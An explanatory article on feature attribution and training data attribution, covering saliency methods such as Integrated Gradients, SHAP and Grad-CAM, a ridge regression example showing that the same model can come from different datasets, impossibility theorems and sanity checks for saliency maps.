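# Explaining what a model learned: input saliency and training data attribution

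## Two ways to ask why a trained model gave an answer

Machine learning models learn most of their behaviour from examples, not from rules written by a programmer. When a model turns down a loan or labels a photograph, the people who built it, use it or are affected by the result may want to know why. Two families of methods offer an answer. An input-level explanation, usually called feature attribution, scores the parts of one input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, by their importance to the model's output. Researchers call it a saliency map when it takes the form of highlighting over the image or text. A training-level explanation, usually called training data attribution, scores the training examples by their effect on the model's behaviour.

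Input saliency and training data attribution answer different "why" questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

### From data to parameters to output

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. The training set is the set of examples a developer uses to adjust the parameters. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a label, the right answer for that input.

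The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope tells how fast the loss rises if that parameter goes up slightly. Training moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

new θ = old θ − η × (average gradient over a few examples)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and η for a small step size. Training a large model takes a very large number of these steps. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), parameters change while the developer builds the model and usually stay fixed after deployment, and a user's prompt is not a parameter. The term "learned adaptation" means a change in a system's behaviour that training produced, so a chatbot that answers differently because the user worded the question differently has not learned anything in this sense.

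Training can use any feature that predicts the labels to lower the loss, and some features predict them only through accidents of data collection. A feature like that, with no real connection to the task, is a spurious signal. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the example of a training set in which most cows stand in grassy fields. A model trained on it may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel.

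A trained model's output can be written as f(x; θ(D)), where the training data D set the parameters θ, and the parameters turn the input x into an output. We can ask why the model gave that output by looking at either x or D. The notation omits other influences on the parameters. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) writes the final parameters as A(D, θ⁽⁰⁾), where A is the training algorithm and θ⁽⁰⁾ are the initial parameters, which may themselves come from an earlier round of training. The order of the training examples can also matter.

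### The question about x and the question about D

One way is to hold the parameters θ fixed and ask how the output depends on the input x. For example, we can cover part of the photograph with a grey square, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes. The other way is to hold x fixed and ask how the output depends on the training set D. Here we can remove an example from D, retrain the model, and see whether its answer to the same photograph changes. The resulting change in output is called the deletion effect, or leave-one-out effect, of that example.

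Koh and Liang (2017) wrote in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that earlier work had explained predictions in terms of a fixed model, whereas they wanted to explain where the model came from. They asked what the model would have predicted if a given training point had been left out of training.

Input saliency and training data attribution are mathematically similar. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that both rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and that they differ mainly in what they score. Their practical requirements, however, are very different. Covering a patch of the input requires one more run of the finished model, while deleting a training example requires a new training run, with access to the training set and the algorithm.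 A developer has both, but an outsider who received only the finished model usually doesn't and has to estimate the effect of the deletion.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also distinguishes a system's output from the process behind it. It allows an explanation to concern either one, and counts information about the development data as part of the process.

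"Local" is another ambiguous word. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) uses it for an explanation of one decision, and "global" for an explanation of how the whole algorithm works. Many input-level methods are also local in a narrower sense, because they describe how the function behaves near one input. This is a real restriction when the function is complicated. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, so a map for one ship is a poor guide to the next. A training-level explanation of one prediction is local in the first sense, since it covers one decision. But it compares the trained function with the functions that other data would have produced, and examining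 the trained function near x does not reveal those other functions.

### Two datasets, one model

A case small enough to work by hand makes the gap exact. Ridge regression fits a linear function to data while penalising large parameters. With two input features the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the fit chooses the w₁ and w₂ that minimise

Σ (w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ − yᵢ)² + w₁² + w₂²

The sum runs over the training points, yᵢ is the label of point i, and the last two terms are the penalty, here with strength 1.

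Dataset A follows a toy problem of Bacha and George. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but all but one of the training points lie on the first axis, so only that one point gives information about the second feature. The points on the first axis are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with labels 1, 2 and −2, and the informative point is (0, 2), with label 2. Dataset B has the same three points on the first axis, but four identical points at (0, 1), each with label 1, replace the informative point.

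No point has two nonzero coordinates, so each parameter can be fitted separately. The first-axis points give w₁ = 9/10 = 0.9 in both datasets. For w₂, the fit to dataset A minimises (2w₂ − 2)² + w₂², which equals 4(w₂ − 1)² + w₂², the expression that the fit to dataset B minimises. Its slope is 8(w₂ − 1) + 2w₂, which is zero at w₂ = 0.8.

Both datasets therefore give f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂. At the input (0, 3), the prediction is 2.4, below the true value of 3 because the penalty pulls the parameters toward zero. Any saliency method that uses only the function gives the same map for both datasets at every input. A method that uses slopes gives 0.9 and 0.8. One that blanks out one feature at a time attributes the whole prediction at (0, 3) to the second feature.

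We now delete one second-axis point from each dataset and fit again. In dataset A, no remaining point moves w₂ away from zero, so w₂ = 0 and the prediction falls from 2.4 to 0. In dataset B, three second-axis points remain and the fit minimises 3(w₂ − 1)² + w₂², so w₂ falls only to 0.75 and the prediction to 2.25.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the second axis | one at (0, 2), label 2 | four at (0, 1), label 1 |
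| Fitted function | 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂ |
| Prediction at (0, 3) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| w₂ after deleting one such point | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prediction at (0, 3) after refitting | 0 | 2.25 |
| Deletion effect | −2.4 | −0.15 |

The deletion effects differ by a factor of sixteen, which matters to anyone relying on the prediction. In A, the prediction depends on one record, so it is worthless if that record was mistyped. In B, four records agree. Removing them one at a time lowers the prediction from 2.4 to 2.25, 2, 1.5 and finally 0, so the early deletions have little effect and the last causes most of the drop. Formulas called influence functions estimate such effects without refitting the model, but they also need the training points.

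Suppose training on two different datasets, A and B, produces the same function. A procedure that receives only the trained function and an input must return the same explanation in both cases, and that explanation cannot correctly describe the training data in both. An explanation computed from the trained function alone therefore cannot identify the data it was trained on, and a better saliency formula would not help because the function does not contain that information.

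A log of the parameters during training doesn't have to contain it either. The quantity to minimise is the same for A and B at every value of w. If both training runs start from the same parameters and use the whole dataset at each step, their parameters match at every step, and so do their checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

Many other candidates give the same function. Sixteen points at (0, 0.5) with label 0.5 do, with a deletion effect of about −0.03. So does a single point at (0, 1) with label 1.6, although it doesn't fit the true rule.

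### Whether this happens outside toy problems

Different datasets can produce the same model even outside linear regression. Rass, König and colleagues (2021) use a counting argument to show this in *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability*, where they treat training as a map from datasets to models and ask whether it has an inverse. Suppose each training record carries H bits of information on average and the model file takes k bits. Once the number of records exceeds k/H, there are more plausible datasets than possible files, so some datasets must share a model. For example, nobody can uniquely recover a gigabyte of training data from a 100-kilobit model. The argument is weaker for a very large network with a small training set, where the file may hold more bits than the data.

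It also leaves open how one would find two such datasets for a real network. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) constructed them one training step at a time. They were studying machine unlearning, in which a company makes a model "forget" somebody's data, often because privacy law requires it. Each training step uses only the average gradient over a small batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. So a company could replace every batch that contained the unwanted record with another that has almost the same gradient, then present a training history in which the record never appears and the model is unchanged. Thudi and colleagues showed that this works on standard models and datasets, up to a small error at each step. They concluded that nobody can prove from the parameters that a model has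 unlearned a record.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) studies attempts to reconstruct training data from a network's parameters. Under certain conditions, long training pushes a two-class classifier's parameters toward a weighted sum of gradients at the training points nearest its decision boundary. An attacker can search for points whose weighted gradients sum to the parameters, and earlier attacks recovered real training images this way. But many other sets of points satisfy the same equation. For example, it still holds if two training points that have the same label and activate the same units are merged into one point between them, or if one point is split into two on either side of it. If the data never vary in some direction, as with pictures whose corner is always black, the false points can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. However, training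 on these false points would not necessarily produce the same network.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) raises a serious objection to making too much of all this. It measures how much of the space of possible data points yields nearly the same gradient as a given point. For linear regression and one-layer networks, that volume shrinks at least in proportion to the allowed difference between the gradients, and a point drawn from a realistic distribution has a vanishingly small chance of falling in it. A forger would therefore have to use odd-looking data, which an auditor could spot if able to inspect the purported data. However, the theorem concerns only replacing one update with a near copy, while the counting argument covers any route to the same final model.

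Outside knowledge can greatly narrow the possibilities. In the experiments of Refael and colleagues, the attack got worse as the attacker knew less about the range in which the data lay, so such attacks succeed partly because of what the attacker already knows. Similar caution applies to *idSCD* (2026), a method for inferring from a model's internals which datasets it was trained on, because its results are statistical evidence and not definitive proof that a developer used a dataset.

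A saliency map can suggest a hypothesis about the training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of image classifier that was very good at recognising horses. Its heatmap for one horse picture highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. This prompted a search of the training images, a collection of nearly ten thousand pictures, which showed that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such tags, a flaw that had gone unnoticed. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap and the two edits established what the classifier responded to, but it took the search through the images to find where that response had come from.

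## How input-level explanations are computed and what can be inferred from them

An input-level explanation needs a trained model, one input and one number to explain, such as an image classifier's score for the class "horse". Each method varies the input in its own way and records how the number changes. When the model is nonlinear, the methods can give different results.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3). If each cake takes one egg and one cup of flour, then x₁ eggs and x₂ cups of flour are enough for min(x₁, x₂) cakes, so one egg and three cups make one cake. How much of that cake should we credit to the egg, and how much to the flour?

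### Gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

The simplest method takes the slope of the score S with respect to each input feature:

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. In the cake example, the slope is 1 for eggs and 0 for flour, because adding a little more egg would make more cake but adding a little more flour would not.

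The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives something like the feature's contribution. For a linear function, the product is exactly the term wᵢxᵢ. The method doesn't fix saturation, since a slope of 0 times an input of 2 is still 0, and it treats a value of zero as "absent". *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. It adds that crisp edges in such a map may come from the photograph rather than the network.

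Their own method deals with a different problem. Gradients can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, which makes the maps speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to n copies of the image, computes the gradient for each copy and averages:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

The score is the average slope in a neighbourhood of x, and σ sets the neighbourhood's size. For the saturated function at x = 2, the average slope equals the chance that the noise pushes x below 1, which is about 0.16 for σ = 1 and practically zero for σ = 0.1. On photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and found that averaging over more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little. They had no correct answer to compare the maps with, so they judged them by eye. Their results show that SmoothGrad maps look cleaner,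 but not that they are more accurate.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by adding up slopes along a whole path. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, collects the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

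For the saturated function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. For the cake, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) passes through the points (α, 3α). Eggs are the scarcer ingredient at every point after the start, so eggs get a score of 1 and flour gets 0.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This holds only if the function is smooth enough along the path. The scores would be undefined for one egg and one cup of flour, because the whole path would run along the line where the two amounts are equal and the function has no gradient. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to the difference in outputs.

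The choice of baseline can change the attributions. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. But a baseline of one egg and no flour also yields zero cakes, and only the flour changes along the path from there, so the flour gets 1 and the egg gets 0. With a black baseline, black pixels again get zero attribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them.

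Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms. One of these, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy this axiom, so none of the three methods could be used to tell datasets A and B apart.

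### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector k in a layer produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map in the last convolutional layer. It averages these gradients over each map to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps and drops the negative values:

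heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

It then stretches the result to the size of the photograph. A bright region contains patterns that, on average, raise the class score.

The main choice in Grad-CAM is which layer to use. If the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the heatmap can pick out a dog but not its collar. Multiplying the heatmap by a pixel-level gradient map gives finer detail. Because Grad-CAM uses an internal layer, two networks with identical outputs can get different heatmaps.

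### LIME and SHAP

LIME needs no gradients and no access to the model's insides, only the ability to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts a person can recognise: words, or patches of similar pixels. They make many copies with random parts missing (deleted words, greyed-out patches) and run the model on each. Then they fit a linear function g to the outputs by minimising

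Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy of the input, z′ lists the parts kept in z, and D is the distance between z and the original. Copies closer to the original count for more. A limit on the number of parts with nonzero weights keeps the explanation short. Each part's weight estimates how much keeping that part adds to the output among nearby copies.

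The width σ strongly affects the explanation. The cake example has four possible copies: both ingredients, egg only, flour only, and neither. Only the copy with both yields a cake. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives each ingredient a weight of ½ and has a constant of −¼, so it predicts ¾ for the complete copy instead of the correct value of 1. As σ shrinks, the copy with neither ingredient stops counting and both ingredients' weights approach 1, because removing either one is enough to prevent a cake.

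Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, discuss the standard measure of such a fit, the average squared error between the model and the simple function over the neighbourhood. They expect a variant of this error to grow as the neighbourhood widens, because the simple function has to match the model over a wider range of inputs. They also warn that neighbourhoods generated with plain random noise can consist largely of unrealistic inputs, so the explanation may describe behaviour that never comes up in use. The parts into which LIME divides an input also limit what it can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no set of present or absent patches can explain.

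SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

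The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. Whichever of the egg and flour is added second gets credit for the whole cake, because there is no cake without both. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets ½, whereas Integrated Gradients gave 1 and 0. The results differ because Integrated Gradients credits the ingredient that limits the output as both increase in proportion, while the Shapley value adds the full amount of one ingredient and then the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

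| Method, at one egg and three cups of flour | Egg | Flour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, all copies equal | ½ | ½ |
| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, missing ingredients set to 0 | ½ | ½ |

Part of the disagreement is a difference of units, because the gradient and SmoothGrad rows show slopes and the others show shares of the output. Much of the disagreement disappears on a linear function. For the ridge regression function 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂ at (0, 3), gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from zero, and SHAP with missing features set to zero all assign 0 to x₁ and 2.4 to x₂.

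Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The scores must sum to the model's output minus a constant for the case where no feature is known. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall. Computing Shapley values exactly requires every subset of features, which is infeasible for an image. Their Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear function as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

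A feature's credit depends on how we fill in the features treated as unknown. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and both average 0. To explain the output at (1, 1), the conditional method fills in an unknown feature with values that fit the known ones. Knowing x₂ = 1 then implies x₁ = 1, so each feature gets ½, even though the model ignores x₂. The independent method fills in the unknown feature without regard to the known ones, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional method but often compute the independent one because it is easier.

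### Scoring the tokens of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. It writes its answer one token at a time. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) groups methods for scoring prompt tokens into four families: those that alter the input, those that fit a simple stand-in model, as LIME does, those that use gradients, and those that decompose the output score.

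Integrated Gradients applies to language models almost unchanged. The path runs from all-zero embeddings to the real ones, and the method usually explains the logit of the next token, which is its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. To explain a whole answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the summed log-probabilities of its tokens. Methods that remove a token have to account for the fact that deleting it shifts every token after it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but lets it hold any token in the vocabulary, then measures how much the actual token raises the probability of the response.

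The bigger complication is that each token the model writes becomes part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If we explain "noir" by scoring both the prompt and the French words before it, "Le chien est" gets much of the credit, because those words make an adjective likely. If we hold the French words fixed and score only the prompt, "black" scores highest. Both explanations are correct, but only the second gives evidence about which English word the model translated.

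Nguyen tested OLMoE, an open model, on 120 short questions. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier output took 29 per cent of the total and the question took 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. A low share for the question in such a map does not mean that the question hardly mattered. Restricting credit to the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and on average only a little over half of the top five stayed there. Even explaining a token's probability instead of its logit changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.62).

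Integrated Gradients scores for OLMoE also fail to add up to the change in the model's output, as they should in theory. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Along the path from zero to the input, the choice of sub-networks changes in jumps that gradients miss. On 60 of the questions, the median mismatch was 121 per cent of the change in output with 50 steps and 47 per cent with 200. Freezing the choice of sub-networks cut the mismatch at 200 steps to 17 per cent. The scores were still useful, since deleting tokens in order of score beat deleting them in random order for 91 per cent of the output tokens.

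For long answers, a common shortcut is to add up the direct effect of each prompt token on each output token. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this misses influence that passes through intermediate steps. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero, rescales the influences on each generated token to sum to 1, and traces them back to the prompt. Suppose an intermediate result gets 0.9 of its influence from sentence A and 0.1 from sentence B, and the final answer gets 0.8 from that result and 0.2 directly from B. The shortcut, applied to the final answer, gives A a score of 0. CAGE gives A 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and B 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

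In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, Walker and Ewetz deleted prompt sentences in order from highest to lowest score and measured how fast the probability of the original answer fell. CAGE beat the shortcut with all five underlying scoring methods on every dataset. It does so by ignoring evidence against an answer and assuming that influence multiplies along a chain, so its scores are a simplified account of what happens inside the model.

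### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large group of methods, it is not safe to infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score near zero that the model ignores the feature, although people often make both inferences.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Write Φⱼ for the score of feature j and μ for the baseline, which may be one input or a whole distribution of them. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the gap between the output and the average baseline output:

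Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

A feature attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), it gives each feature j the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the independent version of SHAP are both linear.

The two assumptions are that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, as a black image normally does, and that the class of possible models includes functions that behave arbitrarily near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, input), can represent such functions.

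Now imagine a user who must decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, say "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and who sees only the scores. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

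specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every possible decision rule. A coin toss achieves ½ and ½, which already meets the limit.

The proof builds pairs of models that differ in exactly the way the user wants to test but get the same score. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, so the slope at x doesn't affect it. For example, with x = 1 and a baseline of 0, three functions can all equal 1 at x = 1 while one rises, one falls and one stays flat between 0.8 and 1.2. If a straight line connects each function to the value 0 at x = 0, all three get a score of 1 − 0 = 1. If the lines go to the value 1 instead, all three get a score of 0, including the two that clearly respond to the feature. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, because the other features can contribute nothing.

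Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to three tasks. For local behaviour, the user asks whether small changes to a feature move the output noticeably. For spurious features, the user asks whether the output depends at all on something like a watermark on an X-ray. For recourse, a loan applicant asks whether raising or lowering some feature would improve the chance of approval. In each case, a complete and linear method is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The plain gradient, which other methods were designed to improve on, solves the local task perfectly if the changes are small enough.

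This result is a worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward functions, but similar failures also occur in simple functions and trained networks. For the curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, varied features by up to 10 per cent of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image test was hard, though, because it scored single pixels, and people usually read a saliency map by regions.

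The remedy they propose is to state the task precisely and then run the model many times. To test whether a feature matters within a range of width δ, try n random values in that range and report a dependence if the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere, and can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, the chance of catching it is

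1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect it 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. That is practical for testing a watermark of ten pixels, but not for searching a whole photograph without knowing which pixels to test.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, which have other failures, or to simple classes such as linear models, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores do reveal the slopes. Nguyen notes that it also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because the scores there don't add up as the theorem requires. The theorem limits only what a user can infer from the scores alone, so a user can still use a saliency map to choose which feature to test by changing the input. It also doesn't make the scores false.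 When a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, a feature's SHAP score is exactly how much that feature moved the output away from its baseline average. Someone can use that score to compare this input with the baseline, but a loan applicant can't be certain from it what to change.

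## What saliency maps show about training

We can learn about training from a saliency map only if the map depends on something that training changed, which is hard to judge by eye. A saliency map for the answer "bird" may outline the bird in a photograph, but an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, draws much the same outline without using a model or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out this resemblance in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned.

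### Random weights and shuffled labels

One test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers but keeps its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. If the saliency map for an image stays the same, it can't have depended on the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They started at the output layer and randomised more and more layers until no learned weights remained, which took 17 stages for Inception.

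Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU unit, which produces crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a picture by a Grad-CAM heatmap, didn't change either. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird's outline was still visible after many stages, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random.

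The other test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until its answers matched the labels on more than 95 per cent of its training images. Because shuffled labels have no connection with the images, a network can only reach this accuracy by memorising them. On new images, the network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing. The test therefore compares a network that learned to recognise digits with one that only memorised its training labels.

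Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed greatly between the two networks, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape of the digit, but the signs changed. An analyst who saw only one of these maps from the network that had memorised random labels could easily mistake it for a reasonable explanation.

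Architecture alone can produce a sensible-looking picture. Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 detector w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient of its output S at pixel (i, j) is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, summed over k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 wherever the detector is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region the detector is active everywhere or nowhere, so the gradient has one value throughout. Near an edge, the pattern of active positions varies and so does the gradient. The map therefore shows edges even if the weights in w are random.

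### Why Integrated Gradients looked unchanged

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply something that depends on the model by something that doesn't, namely the brightness of the pixel. For a linear model and a black baseline, the score is simply the slope times the brightness. Suppose an image has four pixels, and we compare a trained linear model with a random one:

| Brightness | Trained slope | Trained score | Random slope | Random score |
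|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Many heatmaps show the size of each score but not its sign. The scores from both models then put the pixels in the same order, from brightest to darkest, so the two heatmaps look alike and their rank correlation is 1. Keeping the signs lowers the correlation to −0.2. The signs matter because a positive score counts towards the class and a negative one against it.

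The same thing happens in real networks. Adebayo's group first reported its results in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, examined why the method had done so badly. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline these pixels get a score of zero from every network. This alone makes unsigned rankings agree. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are replaced with zeros in the same places.

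When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' saliency maps dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. It fell no further because both maps still contained the image. Multiplying an image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives two results with a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the map values, the correlation fell to zero. They added that this does not make Integrated Gradients trustworthy.

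The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs, so the two groups largely agree on the facts. A program that reads the signed scores can distinguish a trained network from a random one, but a person looking at an unsigned heatmap may not be able to.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication. On Inception, the maps then looked random from the third stage of randomisation, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half that of ordinary Integrated Gradients. The explanation does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, which has no such multiplication and fails because of how it alters the gradients.

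They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive from negative sentences. The explanations changed with or without the multiplication, and their median similarity to the originals was close to zero. A word's embedding has no visible shape like the outline of a bird, and a word's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel. The failure of Integrated Gradients on pictures therefore doesn't carry over to text, though a text explanation that changes with the weights can still be wrong.

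### Objections to the tests

In an MNIST picture the digit is the only thing there, so a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and for the trained network this would be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds the test, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the test uses. They propose to average over the tasks t from which an image x could have come:

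Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained one. A method is insensitive to the model only if this difference is zero.

They then built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network. For example, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one.

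Yona and Greenfeld show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to learned weights, using example maps and tasks designed to make the maps of trained and untrained networks differ. But people usually apply the method to ordinary photographs of one centred object, and a user still can't tell from those maps whether the network was trained.

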